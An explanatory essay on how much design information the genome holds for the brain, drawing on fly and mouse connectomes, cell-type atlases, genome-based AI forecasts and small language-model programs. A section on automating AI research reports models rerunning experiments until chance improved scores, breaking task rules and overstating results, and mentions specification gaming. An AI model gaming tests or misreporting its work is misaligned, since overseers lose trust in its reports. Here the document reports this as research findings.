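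| Hemibrain to FlyWire | 53% |
| Left side of FlyWire to right | 61% |
| Right side of FlyWire to left | 59% |
| Connections of more than ten synapses, in any of these comparisons | Over 90% |

The wiring of two different flies matched only slightly less closely than the wiring on the two sides of one fly, and part of that gap arises because the hemibrain map cuts off some neurons at its edges. Genetic differences between flies therefore probably explain little of the variation. As in the worm, most of the variation is in weak connections. Only 16% of connections had more than ten synapses, but they contained about 79% of all synapses. Strong connections can differ too. One neuron on the right side of the FlyWire brain receives 34 synapses from a cell type that makes none onto the matching neuron on the left side or in the other fly.

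The number of neurons varies much less than their connections do. Outside the parts that process vision, the left and right sides of the fly brain differed by only 27 of their roughly 32,000 internal neurons. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* reports that researchers could match 92% to 99% of the neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) across sides and animals.

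Some of the apparent variation is error, because the software that finds synapses in the photographs misses some and reports others that don't exist. Schlegel and colleagues estimated that such errors could account for about 65% of the differences in strength between the two sides. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, measured the problem directly in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. They compared this circuit in four flies, then changed only the synapse-detection software for one fly. By their main measure, maps of the same fly differed about 80% as much as maps of the two most similar flies. They could test the software on only one fly, but the result suggests that brains are more alike than a simple comparison of maps implies.

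The environment also affects wiring. According to *Imprecision in Vision*, a review of the fly's visual system, flies that develop at lower temperatures form more synapses. Some of the differences between flies raised in different laboratories may therefore come from temperature.

### One genome, two sets of courtship circuits

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and found about 11,700 cell types. They matched 97.5% of the neurons to types in earlier maps. Differences between the sexes are a good test of genetic control because males and females behave differently in courtship without having to learn.

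Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of this difference. Both sexes have these genes but process their RNA differently, and so make different proteins. In the central brain, 89% of the neurons found only in males use at least one of the two genes, compared with about 6% of the neurons that look the same in both sexes.

The effect on the wiring can be very specific. Both sexes have a type of neuron that responds to courtship song. In females it connects to a neuron that makes the fly open her genital plates for mating. In males it connects to neurons in a group that promotes courtship and aggression. Most of the circuit is the same in both sexes, and a small number of genetic switches select one version or the other, so the genome doesn't need two separate plans. As with the burrowing mice, though, we can't infer much from this small difference about how much DNA it takes to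 specify the shared part.

### How much the exact wiring matters

Kenyon cells, which flies need for memory, receive largely random combinations of inputs from the neurons that carry smell signals, and this randomness is useful. The FlyWire fly has about 2,600 of these cells on each side, whereas the hemibrain fly has 1,917. Schlegel and colleagues found that the circuit compensates by adjusting how much excitatory input it receives while keeping excitation and inhibition in the same proportion. The wiring rules evidently work for a range of cell numbers, so the genome doesn't have to specify an exact number.

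Random variation in wiring can change behaviour without impairing the brain. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* describes a simulation of 3,062 neurons in the fly's smell circuit, wired according to the hemibrain. Randomly varying the synapses produced differences like those among real flies, and those differences seem to be why individual flies prefer different smells. The genome argument would not count such a preference as part of the brain's design, because it arises by chance in each fly.

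In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) tested how much the exact wiring contributes to performance. They built networks from the real fly wiring map and from shuffled versions of it, then trained the connection strengths on three visual tasks. All the networks could tell blue circles from yellow ones. Networks with the real wiring told circles from stars correctly 64% of the time, slightly better than networks with shuffled wiring that kept the same distribution of connection lengths. Networks shuffled without regard to length reached 70%, but they needed far more fibre than would be practical in a real brain.

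So on these tasks, the exact pattern of connections gave only a small advantage over a random pattern with connections of similar lengths. But flies didn't evolve to recognise stars, so the exact wiring may matter much more for tasks such as landing or escaping.

Each fly presumably tunes its own circuit for tracking direction, in which case its genome has to supply a way of tuning rather than a set of exact connection strengths. Real flies have different wiring and can all keep track of their direction, even if their sense of it drifts in the dark. Yad and Nabila trained simulated networks on each fly's wiring to remember a direction, and the networks that learned did so to within 1.6 degrees. When they moved the trained settings to another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, about what guessing would give. Changing every connection strength by just 1% was enough to raise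 the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

In *Lost in translation* (2019), Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak argue that human brains must differ in the same way, mainly because the genome has no room to specify every synapse. This reason is not enough, because a short rule can produce an enormous structure that is identical every time. They have better evidence from lobsters, which use a circuit of about 30 neurons to control the rhythm of the stomach. Different lobsters produce the same rhythm with different circuit settings.

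### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain at this level of detail. The largest dense map of mammalian cortex that also includes recordings of neural activity comes from MICrONS, an American project that published its main results in *Nature* in April 2025. It covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and contains some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers showed the mouse videos and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons.

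One of the project's papers reported that neurons with similar responses to the videos were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their fibres came to each other. This would be expected if neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. But the map comes from a single adult mouse, so it can't show which connections another mouse would have, or which existed before this mouse opened its eyes.

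Liu, Li and Chen (2025), in *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits*, looked for a compact description of the same map. They extracted columns of 80 to 100 neurons and trained a network to summarise each column's connections in 32 numbers and then rebuild them. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 128 bytes, whereas one bit for each possible connection among 100 neurons would take over 1,200. However, the 128 bytes don't include what the columns have in common, which the network has to store, and the generated circuits were tested mainly on overall statistics, such as the number of connections per neuron. The result suggests that columns resemble one another, but it doesn't establish how much information is needed to describe the cortex.

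### A table of connections between cell types

Cell types recur more reliably than individual connections, so the genome may specify wiring by type. The simplest way to do this would be with a table that has a row and a column for every type, where each entry gives the strength of the connection from one type to another. For a brain with 5,000 types, the table would have 25 million entries and take up 25 million bytes at one byte each. Kurzweil gives the same figure for the brain's entire design.

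A table of the connections between the fruit fly's 8,453 cell types would take 71 million bytes, at one byte for each ordered pair of types. The fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs, or 45 million bytes, so it couldn't hold this table in full even if it encoded nothing else.

Real tables are much smaller because most pairs of types don't connect. Among the 3,643 types they could match between flies, Schlegel and colleagues counted 572,980 connections that appeared on at least one of the three sides they examined. There are 13.3 million possible pairs, so about 4.3% of them connect. If a fraction p of the pairs connect, specifying which ones takes about

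H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits per pair. For 4.3% this is about a quarter of a bit, compared with eight bits for a full entry. Adding one byte of strength for each connection that exists brings the total to about a million bytes instead of 13.3 million. If the table includes only the connections with more than ten synapses, which nearly always recur, it shrinks to about 190,000 bytes.

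The next table applies the same proportions to larger numbers of types. Applying them to mammals is a guess, since nobody has measured how many of their types connect.

| | Human brain, assuming 5,000 types | Fly brain, 8,453 types |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of types | 25 million bytes | 71 million bytes |
| Pairs that connect | 1.9 million bytes | 5.4 million bytes |
| Pairs with strong connections | 0.4 million bytes | 1.0 million bytes |
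| Whole genome at two bits per base pair | 775 million bytes | 45 million bytes |

Real wiring should compress further. *Heavy-tailed connections support robust neural communication* reports that in flies and worms a few connections have very many synapses and most have few, so the strengths need less than a byte each on average. Kim and Kaiser (2014), in *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome*, wrote the worm's pattern of connections as a grid of ones and zeros, searched for the order of neurons that made the grid compress best, and did the same for randomly rewired networks. The real wiring compressed better, even when the rewired networks matched it in connections per neuron and modularity. They found the same for a coarse map of the fibre tracts between 998 regions of the human brain.

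Related cell types often have similar partners, so a genome can encode their wiring with less information by using molecules that many types share, as in the model by Barabási and colleagues. For the fly, one table could record which of 100 such molecules each cell type has, and a second could give the effect of every pair of molecules. Together the tables would take about 116,000 bytes. Nobody knows whether 100 molecules would be enough to reproduce the fly's wiring.

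These amounts of design are still not trivial. The 1.9 million bytes in the human column are nearly a quarter of the lowest estimate of the brain's share of the DNA that matters, and equal about 76,000 lines of code at Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line. The table also leaves out how many neurons of each type to make, where to put them, how they respond to signals and how their synapses change with experience. For a region that maps the field of view, it would also need a rule for which neurons of one type connect to which neurons of another.

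### Where the mouse's cell types are

The assumption of 5,000 types comes from atlases of the mouse brain that several teams published in *Nature* in December 2023. The teams measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and used software to group cells with similar gene activity. The Allen Institute's atlas, by Zizhen Yao and colleagues, has 5,322 groups, and another by Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and colleagues has about the same number.

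Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, points out in an essay for Asterisk magazine that Chen's team found a disproportionate number of the types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain control hunger, breathing, fear and mating, among other things. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but comparatively few of the types.

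Marblestone takes this as support for a theory by Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little built-in knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by evolution and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. A young squirrel and a human child have similar learning subsystems, but the squirrel's steering subsystem directs its attention to acorns and the child's to faces and voices. If the theory is right, the steering subsystem should need many specialised parts and the learning subsystem few, which is roughly what the atlases show.

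A brain can learn complicated things from simple signals. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman of how babies might learn about hands. The model starts with a built-in detector for one thing making another move. Whatever does the moving is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples from which a general learning procedure can learn what hands look like. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so with a built-in face detector the system can then learn to tell which way someone is looking. The genome would need to specify the two detectors and the learning procedure, but not what a hand looks like.

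It is harder to explain how a fixed instinct can respond to something that didn't exist when the instinct evolved, as when someone feels embarrassed in front of a famous scientist. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. In his example, circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects signs of mild danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A predictor trained on many such occasions also comes to respond to jokes, because jokes have something in common with those occasions in the learned model of the world. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, but Marblestone acknowledges that the details of the overall theory are far from confirmed.

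### Doubts about a uniform cortex

Marblestone's reading assumes that the cortex is fairly uniform, and he once argued against a strong form of this idea. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), he, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Thomas Dean doubted that the cortex repeats a single canonical circuit and thought it more likely combines many different elementary operations. They argued partly that deep learning, which also repeats uniform units, had made little progress in language and reasoning. Deep learning has since progressed in both, so that argument no longer works, but their biological doubts remain.

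Areas of the cortex differ visibly. In monkeys, the primary visual cortex has several times as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as some frontal areas. The layer that receives most of the input from the senses is thick in visual cortex and hard to find in motor cortex. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in two areas of mouse cortex, one for vision and one for planning movements. The areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one area.

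These findings don't rule out a common learning rule, because the same program can run with different settings in different areas. The excitatory neurons in Tasic's study may differ partly because they send their fibres to different places. The rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex learned to process images, are evidence that much of the procedure is shared. But each area's settings are part of the design and take up space in the genome, and nobody has shown that there are only a few of them.

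### Why the number of types is a poor measure

The comparison between regions is also weak because the number of types depends on how finely one sorts the cells, so it is not an amount of information. The Allen Institute's atlas divides the same brain into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes or 5,322 groups. In the fly, Schlegel and colleagues could not find about a third of the types that earlier researchers had proposed from the hemibrain alone.

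Types can also take little information to specify if they resemble each other, because only the differences between one type and the next must be added. Yao and colleagues found that the lower part of the mouse brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has many closely related types, while the upper part, which includes the cortex, has fewer types that differ more. Hundreds of small variations on one neuron might take less DNA to specify than a few very different neurons. A single type could also contain an elaborate learning rule, which would not increase the number of types.

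A genome could create a billion types of neuron by switching 30 genes on or off at random in each cell, much as each fly neuron makes a random set of *Dscam1* proteins. Byrnes agrees, but argues that a genome could not design a separate role for each type. A mutation that improves one type often affects others that use the same gene, and further mutations have to repair the damage. This can work only if the genome has more adjustable features than the design has requirements. He guesses that a genome could design separate roles for a few thousand types. A reader with a background in virology was sceptical, because viral proteins routinely do many jobs at once.

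### What a copy would have to include

If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, a computer program running the cortex's learning rule would have only part of what makes a child learn as it does. It could find patterns in whatever data it received, but nothing would direct it towards faces, speech or other people's intentions. The rule might fit on a few pages, while most of the genetic information for building the brain specified what to learn from.

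The signals may take a manageable amount of code to specify. Byrnes has guessed that the brain's reward circuits amount to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 25 bytes a line, even 100,000 lines would be 2.5 million bytes, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the brain's share of the genome. But the hypothalamus and brainstem may be harder to work out from general principles than the cortex, because they reflect what happened to be useful to a particular species.

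Engineers don't have to copy all of the brain's signals, because they can write their own. Marblestone thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored the range of possible training signals. They would need signals like the brain's mainly if they wanted a machine to learn from as little experience as a child does, or to care about the same things.

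## 2020 to 2026: genome size in AI forecasts, and language models as a comparison

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is short and that people would understand it by 2029. The genome supports only the first claim, because a short program can still take a long time to find. Since 2020, forecasters have used the genome's size to estimate how much computation finding such a program might take. Large language models have become the closest thing to a test of whether a short program can learn to do what people do.

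### Why a short program can be hard to find

Every bit added to a program's length doubles the number of possible programs. The winning Busy Beaver machine can be specified in only 44 bits, but identifying it took decades. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of possible files of that length has about 60 million digits. A computer that had tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang would have covered only those of up to 98 bits, or about 12 bytes, which is less than half the length of the one-line Python program that prints a million digits.

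During the 2010 dispute over Kurzweil's dates, a reader in an online discussion wrote that Myers had no argument against the estimate of the brain's complexity, but that his doubts about the timescale made sense as doubts about search. Even if a million lines of code were enough, the reader argued, nobody had shown that people could find the right million within twenty years. Another reader agreed about the dates but pointed out that Kurzweil expected engineers to scan finished brains and copy them rather than search for the program, so the million lines mattered only as a sign of how exact the copy had to be.

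Programmers regularly write million-line programs without trying all the alternatives, though the counting argument, taken alone, would imply that this is infeasible. They can do it because they test the parts separately and because many different programs would do the same job. *Counting arguments and AI*, an essay on claims that learning is hopelessly hard, points out that such claims assume a problem drawn at random from all possible problems, whereas the problems people care about resemble one another, so a method that works on one often works on others. How long a search takes depends on how much guidance the searcher has, which the genome's length doesn't indicate.

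Evolution was a guided search too, since natural selection kept what worked and mutations changed it a little at a time. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the brains of all the animals in this search performed. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any moment. Most were tiny worms whose nervous systems performed some 10,000 operations a second. Over the 10<sup>16</sup> seconds or so since the first neurons, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

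Even 10<sup>41</sup> operations would be far too few for blind guessing to work. At one operation per guess, they would cover programs of up to 136 bits, or 17 bytes, a small part of one gene. Evolution succeeded because partly working animals could survive and have offspring. But it was wasteful, and Cotra expects engineers to do better. The number of worms depends on the food supply, not on how many an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals breed. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game *StarCraft II* at a professional level, was trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as many as those ancient nervous systems performed in a fraction of a second.

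*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* notes in passing that intelligence might have a much shorter description if the program could include evolution itself. A program that simulated a primitive world and waited for brains to evolve wouldn't have to store anything that evolution discovered. It might be far shorter than the genome, but it would take too much computation to run.

### The genome anchor

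Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI powerful enough to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she derived estimates from six biological quantities, which she called anchors, including the size of the human genome.

For four of the anchors, including the genome, she used this formula:

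training computation = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. Cotra set it at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her central estimate for a human brain. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. K and α come from measurements of how many examples neural networks need as they grow. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples.

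| Anchor | Parameters | Typical horizon | Median training computation, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | Not specified | Not specified | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | Half a minute | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 5 years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
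| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Evolution | Not specified | Not specified | 10<sup>41</sup> |

The genome anchor has 750 million parameters, one for each byte of DNA. Its horizon ranges from one to 32 years because a genome's success depends on whether its owner grows up and has children. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that a single training example therefore lasts several years. Training would take about ten billion years of experience, or two billion five-year episodes. This requires about 30,000 times less computation than training a brain-sized network over similarly long horizons.

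Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only about 10%. She was sceptical that researchers could soon design a network in which so few parameters controlled so much activity. Each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations per second, whereas a parameter in an ordinary network takes part in between one and a hundred each time the network runs. Researchers would need to learn how DNA builds a brain, or invent something equally good. And no one knew whether the usual training methods could successfully search a space of such compact programs. Zador's group used small networks of roughly this form to generate the weights of large ones. But the group found the small networks by retraining the large network hundreds of times, so their work doesn't show that a compact description reduces the compute needed for training.

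She found a looser interpretation more plausible. An ordinary large network might learn most of what it needs from short tasks, and the size of the genome would indicate only how many long tasks it also needs. But she thought that either version should already have produced better results. For example, she supposed that a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might learn a new video game as well as a person does. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If training such a network took only one hour-long example per byte of genome, it would have cost just over $2 million, yet nobody had such a network in 2020. Language models can now pick up many unfamiliar tasks from a few instructions, but the models that acquired this ability have far more than 750 million parameters, so they don't make the anchor more plausible.

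Cotra counted the whole genome and noted that a more careful version would include only the part that concerns the brain. This would make little difference. Counting only the 64 to 115 million bytes of DNA whose sequence matters would cut the training computation by a factor of four to seven, and she had already allowed for the number of parameters being wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

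The assumption about learning matters more. K and α describe neural networks trained by gradient descent, and nobody has measured how many examples it takes to find something like a genome. Genome size limits the length of what evolution's search can produce. Cotra's formula converts that length into an amount of search by treating DNA as if it were a set of neural network weights.

### The forecast six years later

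According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra combined all the anchors with trends in spending and technology, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that a brain uses computation in its own way and that nobody knew how a thinking machine would use it, so there was no reason for the two amounts to match. He also expected someone to discover a different approach well before the 2050s, which would make the calculation irrelevant. This objection applies especially to the genome anchor, because there is no reason a different design would need as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

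In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. Most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022. Her largest error was underestimating how fast training methods would improve. She had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the measured rate was about 200%. Including growth in spending and computing power, the effective computation for training grew 10.7 times a year, whereas she had expected 3.6.

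At the measured rate, effective computation would grow from the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 to the genome anchor's 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> by around 2030. The same growth brings the other anchors closer too, so it isn't evidence that the genome anchor is right. According to Astral Codex Ten, the overall forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days. The size of the genome therefore had almost no influence on the forecast date.

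Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but, so far, wrong about the reason. People kept finding better ways to train large neural networks, much faster than Cotra had assumed, and no new approach has replaced those networks.

### A training method that AI models failed to reinvent

Many of these better ways are short. Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, takes a few dozen lines of code. When a researcher introduced it in October 2024, it cut the record time for training a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Thousands of people had already been working on neural networks for years, and any of them could have written that code.

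*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, directly tested whether AI models could make a discovery of this kind. Epoch AI chose a method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its own mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

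Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous estimate, but it slowed training. Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, which left 15%, apparently from existing techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their reports.

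The experiment shows that a method people can explain in a sentence may take a lot of work to find. Implementing the method was also difficult. Newer models that had evidently memorised details of SDPO also fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the one-sentence description leaves out much of what makes the method work. The test covered only one method, however.

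AI models have done better where experiments are quick. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, improved their starting program mostly by shortening its training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. Training such a classifier takes seconds, so a model can test one idea after another. A training method for a language model may take many hours to test, and a change to a brain's design takes a generation. Two programs of the same length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

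### A language model in 200 lines

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, published a program of 200 lines that trains a language model and then uses it to write. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, says that the file contains the complete algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency." It works like this:

1. Give each letter a number. Karpathy used a list of 32,000 first names as training text.
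2. Create a network with 4,192 weights, all random at first. For each position in a name, the network takes the letters so far and assigns a probability to every possible next letter.
3. Compare these probabilities with the actual next letter. The error is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct letter.
4. Work backwards through the calculation to find out how each weight affected the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it.
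5. Repeat with another name.

After 1,000 repetitions, which take about a minute on a laptop, the program typically gives the correct letter a probability of about one in 11, up from one in 27. It can then invent plausible names such as "kamon" and "karia". ChatGPT's training uses the same loop on a vastly larger scale, with further training to make it hold a conversation.

Karpathy had earlier published nanochat, which covers every step from raw text to a chatbot on a web page. It has about 8,000 lines of code (Willison 2025, *nanochat*). Four hours of training on rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation. After twelve hours, the model slightly outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

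The table compares these programs with two models whose weights are public, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025). Willison mentions that Llama 2 has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to 140 billion bytes. Program sizes are estimated at 40 bytes per line, and training text sizes at four bytes per token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit.

| | Approximate size in bytes |
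|---|---|
| microgpt, program | 8 thousand |
| nanochat, program | 320 thousand |
| Human DNA whose sequence matters | 64 to 115 million |
| Llama 2, weights | 140 billion |
| Llama 2, training text (2 trillion tokens) | 8 trillion |
| Kimi K2, weights | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2, training text (15.5 trillion tokens) | 62 trillion |

Llama 2's weights are about 440,000 times the size of nanochat, which is close to the ratio between a list of the brain's connections and the genome. This is a coincidence, since other pairs would give other ratios. Kimi K2's weights, for example, are more than 100 million times the size of microgpt. But the table shows that a short program can produce a very large and capable network if the network has enough to learn from. In 2010, the brain was the only example of this Kurzweil could give.

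In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or an easily described neural network, that implements artificial intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what counts as the program. If it includes the trained weights, he was right by an enormous margin. If the program may learn from data, 200 lines are enough for the core of a model like GPT-2, and Karpathy writes that later additions haven't changed that core. The network is also easy to describe, because a large language model mostly repeats one kind of layer up to a hundred times or so. But Nielsen meant a program that matches human thought, and the companies that train the strongest models don't publish all their code. Even nanochat, which is meant to be minimal, is eight times his limit.

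Nielsen also thought that the key to intelligence would be simple, powerful ideas, and that people still needed many of them. Microgpt supports him on this. The program fits on a few pages, but researchers took decades to develop the ideas in it. Its method of working backwards through a calculation dates from the 1970s and 1980s, its rule for adjusting weights from 2014, and the general layout of its network from 2017.

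### What the 200 lines leave out

Nanochat relies on PyTorch, a library with millions of lines of code, which in turn relies on chips with tens of billions of transistors. A genome similarly depends on the cell that reads it, but the machinery's contribution is easier to determine in software. Microgpt does the same mathematics without PyTorch, replacing the part it needs with about 40 lines of code that record how each number depends on the others. It still needs Python and an ordinary computer, but neither was designed for learning languages. The libraries and chips add speed but contribute almost nothing else to the design.

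In practice, though, the speed is necessary. On Karpathy's laptop, microgpt performs roughly three million useful arithmetic operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about a billion years.

Large training runs also depend on carefully chosen settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. The right values depend on the model's size and data, and a mistake can waste millions of dollars of computing, so companies first run many small experiments to find good ones. Each value takes up only a few bytes in the finished program, which contains no record of those experiments.

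The training data contribute far more than the machinery does. Developers remove duplicates and poor text, and they choose the mix of books, web pages and code. More importantly, people wrote nearly all of the data, and they write about objects, causes, faces and motives partly because their brains are built to notice such things. A language model can therefore learn from text some of what an infant may have from its genes. As with the brain, anything supplied from outside adds to the description length, and the data may supply trillions of bytes. So the success of language models doesn't show that 200 lines of code could produce the same abilities from an infant's experience, and it shows even less about the earliest humans, who had no text to learn from.

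After training on all this text, a model can continue a document but isn't yet a useful assistant. Developers train it further on conversations that people have written or selected, and then on scores that people, other models or automatic checks give its answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 written demonstrations. If each was about 1,000 bytes long, they totalled 13 million bytes, more than the lowest estimate of the brain's share of the DNA that matters. Companies have since added huge collections of programming and mathematics problems, each with a way of checking the answer. These checks set the goal of the learning, as signals from the brain's steering subsystem do in Byrnes's theory. An estimate of how much design a modern AI system requires should include them, but most are secret.

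### Why models read more than children hear

The model and the child differ most obviously in how much language they need. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses an estimate that a child in a professional American family overhears 11.5 million words a year. That makes 115 million words by the age of ten, or about 150 million bytes when compressed. Many children hear far less and still learn to talk. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Cotra estimates that a person reading without a break would need about a hundred lifetimes of 32 years to read that much. At about three quarters of a word per token, it is 2,000 times as much language as the ten-year-old has heard. For Kimi K2, the figure is about 100,000.

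Part of the gap exists because the models learn much more than a ten-year-old knows, including tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages. Learning language alone seems to take less data. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, and the models still learn much of English grammar. But a child who has heard comparatively few words can also reason about everyday situations, and there are several possible explanations for this.

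One is that the brain has a better learning rule. The genome has room for one, since microgpt's 8,000 bytes are a thousandth of the lowest estimate of the brain's share of the DNA that matters, and a rule a hundred times as long would take up a tenth of that share. The fridge post's figures for university study seem to support this explanation. Thirty-two courses with a 500-page book each come to only four million words, which compress to 5.5 million bytes. But a student arrives with eighteen years of other learning, and a trained language model can also use a textbook that someone has just given it. Nor does room in the genome for a better rule show that the brain has one. If it does, the rule might be short and still take researchers decades to find, as the ingredients of microgpt did.

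Another explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning and passed the results on as innate knowledge. The size of the genome limits how much knowledge could be passed on this way. Even the highest estimate of the brain's share, 95 million bytes, is about a 1,500th of the size of Llama 2's weights, and it has to include everything else that is innate in the brain. No genome could hold a general education, and it couldn't usefully hold the vocabulary of a language either, since children learn whichever language they grow up with.

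The genome could still hold many hints, and a good hint can replace a large amount of data, as the assumption built into a convolutional network does. A hint can also work by changing what the learner sees. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses the finding that people reason better about a rule when the task is to catch someone cheating. Some evolutionary psychologists take this as evidence that people have a built-in ability to detect cheats. The commenter suggests that an innate tendency to look at faces might be enough, because it would fill a child's experience with social information from which such an ability could develop. Similarly, OpenAI's image model CLIP learned from many pictures and captions featuring Spider-Man and developed a neuron that responds to him, although nobody had designed one.

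The remaining explanation is that children get far more data than a count of words suggests, because they also see, touch and move things. Yann LeCun has often made this argument. One retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second. Over the roughly 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, two eyes deliver about 140 trillion bytes, more than twice the size of Kimi K2's training text. The genome doesn't limit the amount of this data, because it comes from outside, and a machine with cameras could have it too.

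Much of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, though, since one moment usually looks much like the next. The fridge post even suggests that what adults say and the laws of everyday physics together contain most of what a child needs from its surroundings. By that estimate, less than 300 million bytes would describe an adult's intelligence, including the genome and everything learned. This is very optimistic, because someone would have to reconstruct years of seeing and handling things from descriptions of them. But the post also points out that children born blind receive almost none of those 140 trillion bytes and still learn to talk and reason, which is a good argument against relying on the volume of visual data. These children can, however, hear, touch things and act on them, which a model that only reads text can't do.
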